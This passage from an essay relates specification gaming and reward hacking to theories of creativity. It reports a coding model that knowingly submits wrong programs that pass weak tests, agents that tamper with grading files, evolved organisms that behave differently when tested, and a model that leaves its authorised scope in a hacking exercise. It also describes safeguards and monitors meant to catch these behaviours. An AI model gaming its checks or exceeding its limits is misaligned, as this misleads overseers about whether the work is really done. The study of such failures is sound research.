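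The same study compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The training raised the rate of specification gaming by between 32% and 170%. Across the pairs, the average rise was 43% in non-coding settings and 301% in coding settings. The training data included many coding problems, so the models may have learned to game specifications from them, but the researchers could not establish this.

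Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, followed a coding model through training to see when it began to distinguish the task from the test. They rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests with known weaknesses, and used a complete set, kept out of training, to check whether its programs solved the problems. They called a program a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. The score on the incomplete tests corresponds to the code's E, and the score on the complete tests corresponds approximately to the designer's E.

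At several points in training, the researchers asked the model about the same set of hacks. At step 40, its reasoning treated 82% of them as correct solutions and acknowledged that 11% were wrong. By step 200, it treated 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% were wrong. In one late example, the model wrote that its program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests, so it would submit the program. The model could judge whether a solution was correct from around step 27, long before it began hacking frequently at around step 164.

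A model might describe the task correctly without that description influencing what it does. To test for this, Beigi and colleagues suppressed the model's activity patterns associated with judging correctness, predicting what the tests would accept and reasoning about exploits. The hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%. The model also wrote fewer partly correct programs that passed the weak tests. These patterns are therefore not specific to hacking, but they do seem to affect which programs the model submits.

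A model's written reasoning does not show everything the model represents. The model more often showed that it understood how an exploit worked when asked directly than in its written reasoning, which supports Cole and colleagues' decision to rely on commands.

The model also retained information about the gap between the task and the tests after it mostly stopped hacking. At about step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched a copy of the model to the complete tests. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but it could still explain the old hacks about as often as before when asked. After 80 steps they brought back the incomplete tests, and frequent hacking returned within 22 steps.

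## Does leaving the designer's space count as transforming it?

The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained could recognise a wrong program and submit it anyway. It broke the rule that a program should solve the problem without proposing a different one. Most exploits are like this, which is the simplest reason to doubt that "transformational" is the right word for them.

### Breaking a rule and changing it

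In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Boden writes that a supposedly impossible idea can come about only if the creator radically transforms the existing style. By that standard, the program that walks through the missing wall to cell 7 has transformed nothing, because the designer's track still runs from 0 to 5. Similarly, a chess player who moves a piece while the opponent is out of the room hasn't changed the rules of chess.

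The best reply is that an aberration can still give someone a reason to change the rules. Wiggins suggests a response that depends on how many of the aberrant results are valuable:

- If all the aberrant results are valuable, change R to admit them.
- If only some are, change R to admit those, and change T so that the search stops producing the others.
- If none are, change only T.

The creator's audience decides what is valuable. Wiggins points out that in the benzene case, chemists judged a theory by how well it explained the chemical data, a standard that did not depend on the shape of molecules. The ring was therefore the best theory under the old E, which gave chemists a good reason to change R.

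Most exploits fail at this point. Sims did not want creatures that swam by exploiting calculation errors, so the aberration was pointless by his E and he had no reason to change his idea of swimming. The speedrunners who allow a jump to the end credits are much closer to Kekulé. They already valued finishing a game quickly, the glitch let them finish faster than ordinary play did, and they wrote rules that permitted it.

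### Awareness and happy accidents

Wiggins treats transformation as exploration at a higher level, the meta-level, where the search moves through rule sets instead of concepts. The rules are expressions in some language, so a second search can start from the current R and T, produce altered versions and rate them. At a minimum, a new pair of rule sets is worth having if it adds a concept that scores well under E. On the track, an ordinary search tries walks such as 2-3-4-5. A meta-level search would try definitions of the track, such as "cells 0 to 5" or "cells 0 to 7", and compare the walks they allow.

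The awareness condition comes from this, because a creator can hardly search through alternatives to its rules without representing those rules in some way. Wiggins connects the condition with the common view that self-awareness distinguishes an artist from a craftsperson, and puts happy accidents in a separate category of "serendipitous" creativity. The twitching swimmers and the Q*bert agent did not represent the rules they broke, so their exploits belong in that category at best.

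Demke and Ventura (2024), in *Overcoming Algorithmic Bias as a Measure of Computational Creativity*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They give a puzzle in which 8809 = 6, 7856 = 3 and the solver must find the value of 6666. The answer is 4, the number of holes in the digits. Mathematicians tend to miss this because they look for arithmetic, while a child in kindergarten may see it at once. The mathematicians might well call the child creative, but the child had no arithmetic habit to overcome. An evolutionary search is like the child, since it starts with no assumption that the track has a left wall.

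Their formal test applies to a system that rates its own search strategies. The system overcomes a bias if it meets three conditions:

1. It first rates some strategy that finds nothing valuable above every strategy that does, by more than a set margin.
2. It later reverses this rating, again by more than the margin.
3. By then, it has found something valuable with one of the better strategies.

Suppose that only scores above 5 count as valuable on the track, and the margin is 0.5. A system might begin by rating "only step right" at 0.9 and "step either way" at 0.3. If it ends by rating them at 0.2 and 0.9 and has reached cell 7, it passes. The margin in the second condition excludes a system that "gets lucky" and finds cell 7 without coming to prefer the strategy that led there. Even a system that passed would have overcome its own preference for stepping right, not the designer's belief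 in the left wall.

Awareness is necessary but not sufficient for transforming a space. Some searchers, including the coding model, arguably now meet this condition, at least in a modest sense. But an agent that represents a rule can either propose a better one or break the rule on purpose, and the coding model broke it.

A better reply is that the creator who has the accident need not be the one who understands its value. Kekulé's daydream, if it happened, was also a happy accident, and it mattered because he saw what a ring would do for the theory. When a program finds an exploit by accident, the designer could be the one who understands its value.

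### What a designer learns from an exploit

In *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory*, Espírito Santo, Wiggins and Cardoso (2024) treat learning as a key part of transformational creativity. In their example, a customer asks a record shop assistant for "grey music", a genre the assistant doesn't know. The customer never defines it but names songs that belong to it, starting with "Le Freak" by Chic. After each song, the assistant may revise a set of rules for what grey music is. The learner in this theory can be anything that turns data into hypotheses, including a machine or a team of people.

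The designer of a search resembles the assistant, and each run of the program is like another song, an example of what the system can do. An exploit is a run that the designer's rules did not allow for. If the designer then revises the rules, a conceptual space has changed. The program and the designer might share the credit, as members of a team would.

Espírito Santo and colleagues argue that novelty is in general neither necessary nor sufficient for transformational creativity. It is not sufficient because a new event need not lead to new rules. For example, people had probably triggered the endless bonus in Q*bert before anyone realised what it was worth. It is not necessary because a designer may revise a rule only after seeing a familiar fault for the tenth time. In the extreme case, no exploit could change the conceptual space of a designer who is a "dumb visionary", the theory's term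 for a learner that gives the same answer whatever the data.

But it matters which rules the designer revises. A program's runs show the designer what the code can do, and so what the implemented space contains, but not what the designer should accept. *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes scientific models from engineering models. A scientific model describes something that exists, and it is wrong if it disagrees with reality. An engineering model describes what somebody means to build, so if a bridge collapses, the fault lies with the bridge. The same software can have both an engineering model that specifies it and a scientific model based on watching it run, and the two can differ.

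A designer who has never seen an exploit may use one model both to predict what the simulator will do and to describe what they want from it. Sims presumably expected and wanted creatures to swim by pushing against water. When the twitching swimmers showed that his expectation was wrong, his scientific model of the simulator changed, but his engineering model didn't, because he still wanted the same thing. The reply about the designer's space establishes less than it seems to, because almost every exploit that a designer understands changes the designer's beliefs about the code, but few change the intended space.

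The comparison with benzene also fails here. The theory of carbon strings was a scientific model, and benzene existed whether or not the theory allowed it. Chemists therefore had to change the theory, but the designer of the track does not have to accept cell 7.

It is also unclear who deserves the credit. In the record shop, the customer supplies the data, but Espírito Santo and colleagues note that nature could do so instead. Benzene supplied chemists with awkward data, but people don't credit it with transforming chemistry. A search algorithm does more than supply data. It tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score well, so it seems fair to credit it with finding the result. If a person then writes a rule to admit the result, as the speedrunners did, that person gets the credit for changing the rules.

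### Private and unstated rules

Halina's case for Move 37 relied on Boden's view that a conceptual space belongs to a social group. Wiggins likewise treats R as something that the creators in a field largely agree on, which is why even a small change in R can have the effect of a paradigm shift. One programmer's assumption about the left wall of a track isn't shared in this way, so a critic could say that breaking it surprises only the programmer and doesn't change how any group thinks.

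But Boden does not always require a group. The 2010 essay says that in the deepest kind of creativity, people think something they could not have thought before, given the "conceptual spaces in their minds". A single mind seems to be enough, just as an idea can be new to one schoolchild. Many of the assumptions that exploits violate are also widely shared, even if nobody in the project wrote them down. For example, physicists agree that a body can't gain momentum by hitting itself, and programmers agree that sorting a list shouldn't empty it.

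Vagueness is a more serious problem than privacy. In the record shop, the assistant can never be certain of having the right definition, because any finite list of songs fits more than one genre. The customer can't be certain either after hearing a finite number of the assistant's suggestions. Anyone who infers a designer's R from the results the designer has accepted or rejected has the same problem.

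Suppose the designer of the track rejects the path 2-1-0-7. Two different rules would explain this:

- A program must stay in cells 0 to 5.
- A program must move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is.

On the version of the track that wraps from cell 0 to cell 5, the path 2-1-0-5 is allowed by the first rule but not by the second. We can't infer from the designer's verdict on cell 7 which rule the designer had in mind, or whether they had worked out either one.

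The verdict is still enough to classify 2-1-0-7 as unintended. To call it transformational, Boden requires the critic to identify the principles that made the idea impossible, and the critic might invent a principle afterwards to fit the surprise. Evidence from before the surprise helps guard against this, such as a written specification or a check in the code meant to enforce the rule. The code for the track blocks steps past cell 5, which is decent evidence that the designer also meant to block steps past cell 0.

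If nobody can say what the rules were, the claim that an exploit transformed them is too vague to be wrong. That is a good reason not to call the exploit a transformation, though people who write search programs don't need to settle the question.

### When every bug breaks an expectation

A bug is by definition something the programmer did not want, so every bug breaks some expectation. Breaking an expectation therefore shouldn't be enough to count as transformation, because a misspelt menu would then count along with non-Euclidean geometry.

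The formal definitions do little to prevent this. In Wiggins's version, the meta-level sorts possible systems into acceptable, valuable and reachable ones. Ritchie objects that Wiggins never defines when one system is a transformation of another, and proposes that system B is a transformation of system A if a meta-level search can get from A to B and the two systems differ in how acceptable they rate concepts. Ritchie concedes that a difference over a single concept would be enough, and that people who see transformation as radical change might want to add to this definition.

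Because acceptability is a number from 0 to 1, the definition is even more permissive. A designer who raised cell 7's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 would have transformed the conceptual space, even though cell 7 would still be below the threshold of 0.5 and therefore outside it.

Wiggins also concludes that changing the rules to add only one concept need not be more significant than a discovery within the old rules. A concept inside the space can be so hard to reach that finding it is the greater achievement. Move 37 is a good example if it counts as exploratory.

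One way to avoid triviality is to look at how much else the changed rule makes possible. According to *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025), transformations change a field's "enabling constraints", the assumptions that determine which products are intelligible in it, and so drastically alter what people can produce. Replacing strings with rings opened up aromatic chemistry, while removing the left wall only adds cells 6 and 7.

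A count of new possibilities should include only results that are valuable under the relevant E. If Sims had dropped the rule that momentum is conserved, he would have admitted an endless variety of movements and wanted none of them. Under the designer's E, most exploits score zero. A speedrunning community that accepts a glitch may gain a whole category of new runs, so its change of rules is more than trivial.

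### Novelty relative to a model

Researchers who study open-ended evolution, the continuing production of new forms, similarly need to say when a simulation has produced something new in kind. Banzhaf and colleagues define novelty relative to a model of the system and a meta-model, the set of concepts used to build the model. In their scheme, a change within the model is variation, a change that requires a new model is innovation, and a change that requires new concepts is emergence. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adopts the scheme but calls the three types exploratory, expansive and transformational novelty.

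The track gives a simple example of each. For the last, suppose the program can also write to the file where the computer stores its score.

| Kind of novelty | What has to change | Example, given the designer's model |
|---|---|---|
| Variation, or exploratory | Nothing | The program stops in cell 4 for the first time |
| Innovation, or expansive | The model | The program stops in cell 7 |
| Emergence, or transformational | The concepts behind the model | The program raises its score by editing the file |

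The designer's model already has cells, so a seventh or eighth cell requires no new concept. Banzhaf and colleagues give an almost identical example of innovation, in which a variable takes a value outside the range the model allows. Files are a new concept for a model that had only positions and moves. All three results are variation relative to a full description of the computer.

This grading helps answer the charge of triviality. It puts many simulator bugs in the middle row and keeps the last row for results that need a new idea to describe them. The evolved radio belongs in the last row if the experimenters' model of the circuit could not represent radio reception. Taylor says the three kinds of novelty correspond closely to Boden's exploratory, combinational and transformational creativity. For exploits, the middle kind of novelty does not match combinational creativity well, since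 stopping in cell 7 does not combine familiar ideas.

Taylor makes an argument close to the one about two rule sets. Taylor writes that the room for new forms in biology "was always there" in physics and chemistry. An expansive or transformational novelty leaves the real system's state space unchanged but reveals a "deficiency in the model", which the observer then has to enlarge. In the terms used here, the implemented space stays the same, and someone's description of it was too small.

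Taylor also explains how a search can reach such results. A component may have properties in several domains, such as mechanics and electricity. Evolution selects it for a property in one domain, and another property then proves useful in a different domain. Taylor calls this kind of component a transdomain bridge. The metal tracks on Layzell's circuit board are an example, because they carried current between components and also worked as an aerial. The coordinate of the distant tic-tac-toe mark is arguably another, because it was a position on the board and also determined how much memory the opponent needed. Taylor thinks that most evolutionary programs lack such components, and that those with simulated physics benefit from them most.

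The two schemes classify repeated discoveries differently. Banzhaf and colleagues compare a novelty with the current model, so once the designer has added cell 7 to the model, the next program to stop there counts only as variation. Taylor compares it with the observer's initial model, so the second visit is as expansive as the first. Taylor's choice suits exploits better, because a bug remains a bug after it becomes known, as the trick of luring Coily off the pyramid showed.

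Neither scheme can identify an exploit, however. Taylor suggests that flight could be a transformational novelty among virtual creatures that had only moved on land. A creature that evolved working wings and one that flew because of a collision error would require the same new concept. Only the designer's view of what counts as flying distinguishes them, and a model of what happens doesn't include that view.

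### Transformation as a matter of degree

Some researchers doubt that there is a clear boundary between exploratory and transformational creativity. Wiggins calls it "ill-defined", partly because Boden did not separate the rules of a field (R) from the technique a creator uses (T). Suppose someone reaches a concept that nobody had reached before. The rules may have always allowed it, and the creator's old technique finally got there. The creator may instead have adopted a new technique, which Wiggins calls T-transformation, or changed the rules, which he calls R-transformation and which corresponds to Boden's transformational creativity. An outsider who sees only the finished concept often can't tell which of these happened.

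One could therefore treat the whole universe of concepts as a single space and call everything exploration. Wiggins considers this, but keeps the distinction between exploration and transformation by moving it to the meta-level.

Thornton (2007), in *How thinking inside the box can become thinking outside the box*, recasts Boden's scheme in quantitative terms and treats exploration and transformation as a continuum. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* also regards the difference as one of degree, and describes a working program that draws spaceships for computer games in two alternating phases. In the exploration phase, the program searches for ships that differ as much as possible from each other. In the transformation phase, a neural network learns to compress the pictures into a few features, which the program uses in the next search to measure how much ships differ.

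The constraints stay the same throughout. Every ship must be in one piece and fill at least half the height and width of the picture. The earlier searches could in principle have found all the later ships but were very unlikely to. In Wiggins's terms, this is T-transformation, and it resembles a painter taking up a new technique.

Luke and Cronin (2026), in *Transformation Is All You Need*, go further and drop rules of validity altogether. They describe a creator's space by a probability distribution:

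P(*r* | *L*)

The distribution gives the chance that the creator finds the result *r* next, given the list *L* of results so far. Some results are so exotic that the creator is unlikely to find them. On this view, benzene "was not invalid to Kekulé", only so unusual that he was unlikely to see it. A transformation replaces the distribution with another that makes valuable and novel results more likely. A transformation need not be historic. For example, a golf teacher who tells a pupil to hold the club like a bird has passed on a new distribution.

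They also respond to Wiggins's description of transformation as exploration at a higher level. They accept that transformation is a search, but expect it to be much slower than ordinary exploration and to have a different goal. For example, a way of seeing a problem might be rated by the best or average value of everything the creator has made with it so far.

Luke and Cronin want to inspire better algorithms, and for that purpose likelihood may be all that matters. But likelihood can't replace R in classifying exploits, because a result can be easy to find and still be unacceptable. After three steps, a program that starts at cell 2 and moves left or right at random has a one in eight chance of being at cell 5, the intended solution, and the same chance of being at cell 7, the exploit, so we need the designer's rule to distinguish them.

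Without rules of validity, the designer could exclude exploits only by giving them low value ratings. A program that gets stuck in cell 3 and one that jumps to cell 7 could then both get low ratings, which would not show that the first did the task badly and the second left the track. The purpose of an intended space is to make that distinction.

Views based on degree are more convincing when they concern acceptability itself, as with swimmers that gain only a little free energy. Although Ritchie thinks many creative genres have fuzzy boundaries of this kind, such boundaries still have clear cases on each side.

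### A relative claim and a weaker one

Two claims survive these objections. The stronger one is that admitting *x* would require changing the rule set R. Anyone who makes this claim has to state the rules, say what kind of thing counts as a concept, and give the date if the rules have changed. For the track, the claim is that admitting cell 7 as a final position would require changing the designer's rule that positions run from 0 to 5. This is true whether or not the program had information about the rule, and whether or not anyone ever changes it. The claim identifies what a transformation would have to change, without implying that one took place.

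The weaker claim is that *x* is an aberration under the designer's rules and scores well under the code's E. This requires only a reliable judgement that *x* falls outside the designer's rules, even if nobody can reconstruct the rule behind that judgement. The claim applies to the twitching swimmers, the vibrating soft robots and the edited chess positions. It may not apply to the paused Tetris game, because it is unclear whether Murphy's idea of playing excluded a permanent pause.

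An actual transformation requires somebody to change R, as the speedrunners did.

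## Repair: changing the code or changing the intent

Most designers change the code to match what they intended, but speedrunners who accept a glitch change the intended space to match the code.

### Which rules to change

Wiggins suggests that a learning program could follow his advice on when to change R and when to change T, using the aberrant results as training examples. It would learn to change R to admit the valuable results and to change T to stop producing the worthless ones. Changing R may also let in other concepts or shut out old ones, and changing T may lose valuable concepts or produce new aberrations. Wiggins also warns that training T just to match R could limit the system's creativity. AlphaGo could not have played Move 37 if DeepMind had trained it never to depart from the experts' convention.

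This advice doesn't cover exploits, because Wiggins gives each system a single E, while in an exploit the code's E differs from the designer's. On the track with the missing wall, cells 6 and 7 are a perfect aberration by the code's E, so the designer should accept them, but they are worthless by the designer's E, so the designer should change T. But an evolutionary algorithm follows the score, so if the designer only changes how it varies its candidates, the search may find another way to cell 7, which still has the highest score. The designer needs to change the simulator or the score, and Wiggins leaves open how E should change.

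| Repair to the track | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block the step left from cell 0 | The code's R | No program can reach cells 6 and 7 |
| Score cells 6 and 7 as 0 | The code's E | Programs can reach them but gain nothing |
| Cap the score at 5 | The code's E | Walking left earns as much as walking right |
| Try only programs that step right | T | The search also misses cells 0 and 1 |
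| Accept cells 6 and 7 | The designer's R | The exploit becomes a solution |

Many searches would still walk left if the designer capped the score. Blocking the step is best here because the fault is in the simulated track. Cheney's team and Sims also repaired their simulators, whereas the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve mostly repaired their scores, for example with exact checking. Accepting the exploit makes sense only if cells 6 and 7 serve the designer's purpose in setting the task, because otherwise the result is still a failure.

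### Repairs that led to new exploits

Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump as high as possible. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but it occasionally also produced tall, rigid towers that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground.

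Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and appeared to jump nearly ten times as high, but watching them showed that they were falling over instead. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

The new score followed a single block, but in a jump every block leaves the ground at once. If *z*ᵢ(*t*) is the height of block *i* at time *t*, a closer measure would be:

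score = the maximum over *t* of [the minimum over *i* of *z*ᵢ(*t*)]

This measure is the greatest height that the lowest part of the body reaches. A tower would score zero, and a somersaulting creature would score little because its head is near the ground when its foot is high. But a creature with a heavy body on light legs a metre long could still exploit the measure by suddenly pulling its legs up. If that took a fifth of a second, the body would fall about 20 cm in the meantime, and the lowest block would briefly be about 80 cm up, although the creature had never pushed off.

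Krcah could tell from the towers that the score should not reward standing still, but not what else a jump requires. The track's designer had a similar problem, because two different rules would each exclude the path they had rejected.

Charles Ofria's digital organisms got around two repairs. Ofria was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. Performing certain tasks let an organism run its code faster and so copy itself faster, and he used the isolated test to separate this advantage from robustness to harmful mutations. The organisms first evaded the test by not copying themselves when they received its fixed inputs.

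Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates went on rising, because organisms had evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability *p*. It passes the test if it happens not to perform the task there, and it benefits if it performs the task later. With one test and one later opportunity, the chance of both is:

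(1 − *p*) × *p*

The chance of success is highest, at ¼, when *p* is ½. More testing would not have solved the problem. If an organism had to pass nine tests before its opportunity, the best value of *p* would be 0.1, and the organism would still succeed about 4% of the time.

The repair that finally worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent, without a separate test, and immediately removed any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. The isolated test had the same weakness as a checker that looks at only eleven points of a function, because organisms could behave differently outside it.

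### Making the unreliable parts of a simulator random

Krcah and Ofria repaired faults after they had appeared. Nick Jakobi, who like Thompson worked at the University of Sussex, wanted to evolve controllers in simulation that would also work on real robots, so he developed a way to stop evolution from depending on a simulator's faults. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) starts from the premise that simulators inevitably leave out most of the world and model the rest inaccurately.

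Jakobi uses the term "base set" for the interactions that a simulator deliberately models. It might include how an infrared sensor responds to nearby objects, or how the wheels respond to the motors. A simulator also has what he calls "implementation aspects", such as arbitrary values that fill gaps in the model. A controller that depends on these aspects will probably fail on the real robot.

Jakobi, in *Running Across the Reality Gap*, sets out the method in seven steps:

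1. Define the behaviour precisely.
2. Identify the base set, meaning the features of the world that the behaviour needs.
3. Model how these features affect each other and respond to the controller.
4. Model how they affect what the controller senses.
5. Design a fitness test with enough trials that only reliable controllers get the top score.
6. Vary the implementation aspects at random from trial to trial, so that any controller that depends on them is unreliable.
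7. Vary the base set as well, by enough to cover the inaccuracies in the model but not so much that no reliable controller can evolve.

This would work on the track without anyone rebuilding the left wall. Suppose a step left from cell 0 led to a random cell from 0 to 7, chosen afresh in each trial. Three steps left would earn 3.5 points on average instead of 7, while three steps right would still earn 5. Cell 7 would remain in the implemented space, but trying to reach it would earn less on average than stepping right.

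However, the number of trials matters. In any one trial, a program that takes three steps left has a one in four chance of landing in cell 6 or 7 and beating a program that walks right. A search that tested each variant only once, as the Q*bert search did, would often favor the left-stepping program by chance.

Jakobi tried the method on an eight-legged robot with 16 motors. The simulator did not accurately model colliding legs or a belly dragging along the ground, because neither happens when the robot walks properly. It calculated the speed of each side by adding up the movements of the legs, giving more weight to legs closer to the ground. For example, suppose two low legs with a weight of 0.8 each move the robot forward by 0.1, while two raised legs with a weight of 0.2 each swing 0.1 the other way:

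0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.12

The simulation lets raised legs move the robot, which is physically wrong because a leg in the air can't push it. But a controller gets the highest speed in the simulation by lifting the legs that move the wrong way as high as possible, and this also works on the real robot. Jakobi reports that the evolved behaviour transferred perfectly. In the 1997 experiments, another robot had learned to steer towards a triangle rather than a square under very noisy conditions.

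The method still depends on somebody knowing which parts of the simulator to make random. A designer who believes in the left wall has no reason to randomise what happens beyond it. Too much noise can also do harm. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (2007) describes a study by Jakobi and colleagues showing that controllers may evolve to rely on the noise.

Roboticists still combine noise with other precautions. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) cites Jakobi's work on noise, and its researchers also checked each component of their simulated robot before using it. They scored the robots only on time spent over food, because they were studying how communication arises and a bonus for signalling would have made signalling part of the goal.

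### Safeguards for training coding agents

Coding agents can exploit weak tests, read leaked solutions or alter the grading files, so their developers need several repairs at once. Reflection trained Beam, a model with downloadable weights, on over 100 million attempts at coding and other tasks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Some of the safeguards limited what an agent could do, which changes the code's R. Reflection graded each submitted patch in a separate environment, so an agent's changes to its own environment could not carry over into the grading. If GenProg's target files had been kept in such an environment, the program that deleted them while running could not have reached them. Reflection also removed later versions of the code, and other material that might reveal the solution, from the agents' repositories.

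Other safeguards changed the score. A language model judge checked each submission that passed its tests for signs of an exploit. If it found one, the submission earned no more than a failed attempt of the same length. Reflection updated the judge's instructions during training as Beam found new exploits, and removed some tasks in which they appeared. Reflection also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs of intent to cheat but did not penalise those signs, presumably to avoid training the model to hide its intent, much as Ofria's test had selected for organisms that hid their speed.

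Before training on software tasks, Reflection checked them for two opposite mismatches. One model tried to write wrong or incomplete solutions that would pass the tests, which would put them in the implemented space but outside the intended one. Another looked for reasonable solutions that the tests would reject for lacking details the task never mentioned. Such tests accept only part of the intended space, typically the solutions their author foresaw. Reflection discarded tasks that failed either check.

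The security company Gray Swan later tested whether Beam would break a stated limit to finish a task. In 6 of 44 episodes, Beam adopted an insecure fix that passed the tests. In a hacking exercise, it stayed within its authorised scope in all five episodes where it could succeed that way, but left it in four out of five where it could not. These samples are small and don't show how Beam would have behaved without the safeguards. Still, the results suggest that repairing the training tasks did not make Beam stay reliably within stated limits elsewhere.

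### Deciding in advance which rules may change

*Universe of Thoughts* tries to specify beforehand which rules a language model may break. With *H* for the fixed requirements and *R* for the changeable rules, the allowed solutions to a problem *P* are:

*S*(*P*, *H*, *R*) = {*s* : *s* addresses *P* and satisfies both *H* and *R*}

In the transformational version of the method, the model lists assumptions in *R* that it could change and proposes five changes. It keeps a change only if the goal stays the same, the core difficulty remains and new solutions become possible. It then searches for solutions under the new rules.

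In one test, the model had to control traffic on a one-lane bridge to minimise the average delay. The fixed requirements were no new infrastructure and traffic in only one direction at a time. Another task was to design an electricity tariff that reduces peak demand, and a third was to strengthen ties between social groups. Ten doctoral students rated the solutions for novelty and usefulness, and the two ratings were averaged into a creativity score from 0 to 1. The rule-changing method scored 0.68 on the bridge and 0.62 on electricity, while the best other methods using the same model scored 0.65 and 0.56. On the social task it scored 0.55, just below the best score of 0.56.

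It did much worse at proposing scientific hypotheses. On 100 such tasks, with a different model, it came sixth out of seven methods and won 17.3% of its comparisons. A version that explored under fixed rules came first with 32.7%. Changing the rules may still have helped a little, because a judge preferred the full method to a copy without that step in 54.2% of comparisons. Of the 12 largest failures, seven involved reasonable rule changes that the model did not turn into good hypotheses. The other five involved poor changes that had passed all three checks.

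The method works only as well as the list of fixed requirements. In the three design tasks, the feasibility score checked only written constraints. Suppose 100 cars are waiting on one side of the bridge and one car on the other. Letting the single car cross first would delay each of the others by a minute, adding 100 minutes of waiting in total, whereas making the lone driver wait an hour would add only 60. The policy with the lower average delay therefore makes that driver wait the hour, and it meets every stated requirement. The electricity task protects medical equipment but does not mention heating, so a tariff that leaves poor households cold on winter evenings could also pass.

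A requirement missing from *H* may even end up among the assumptions the model can change. In the track example, the designer could prevent this by stating in *H* that there is a wall on the left, but a designer who thought to do so would probably also have checked that the code included the wall.
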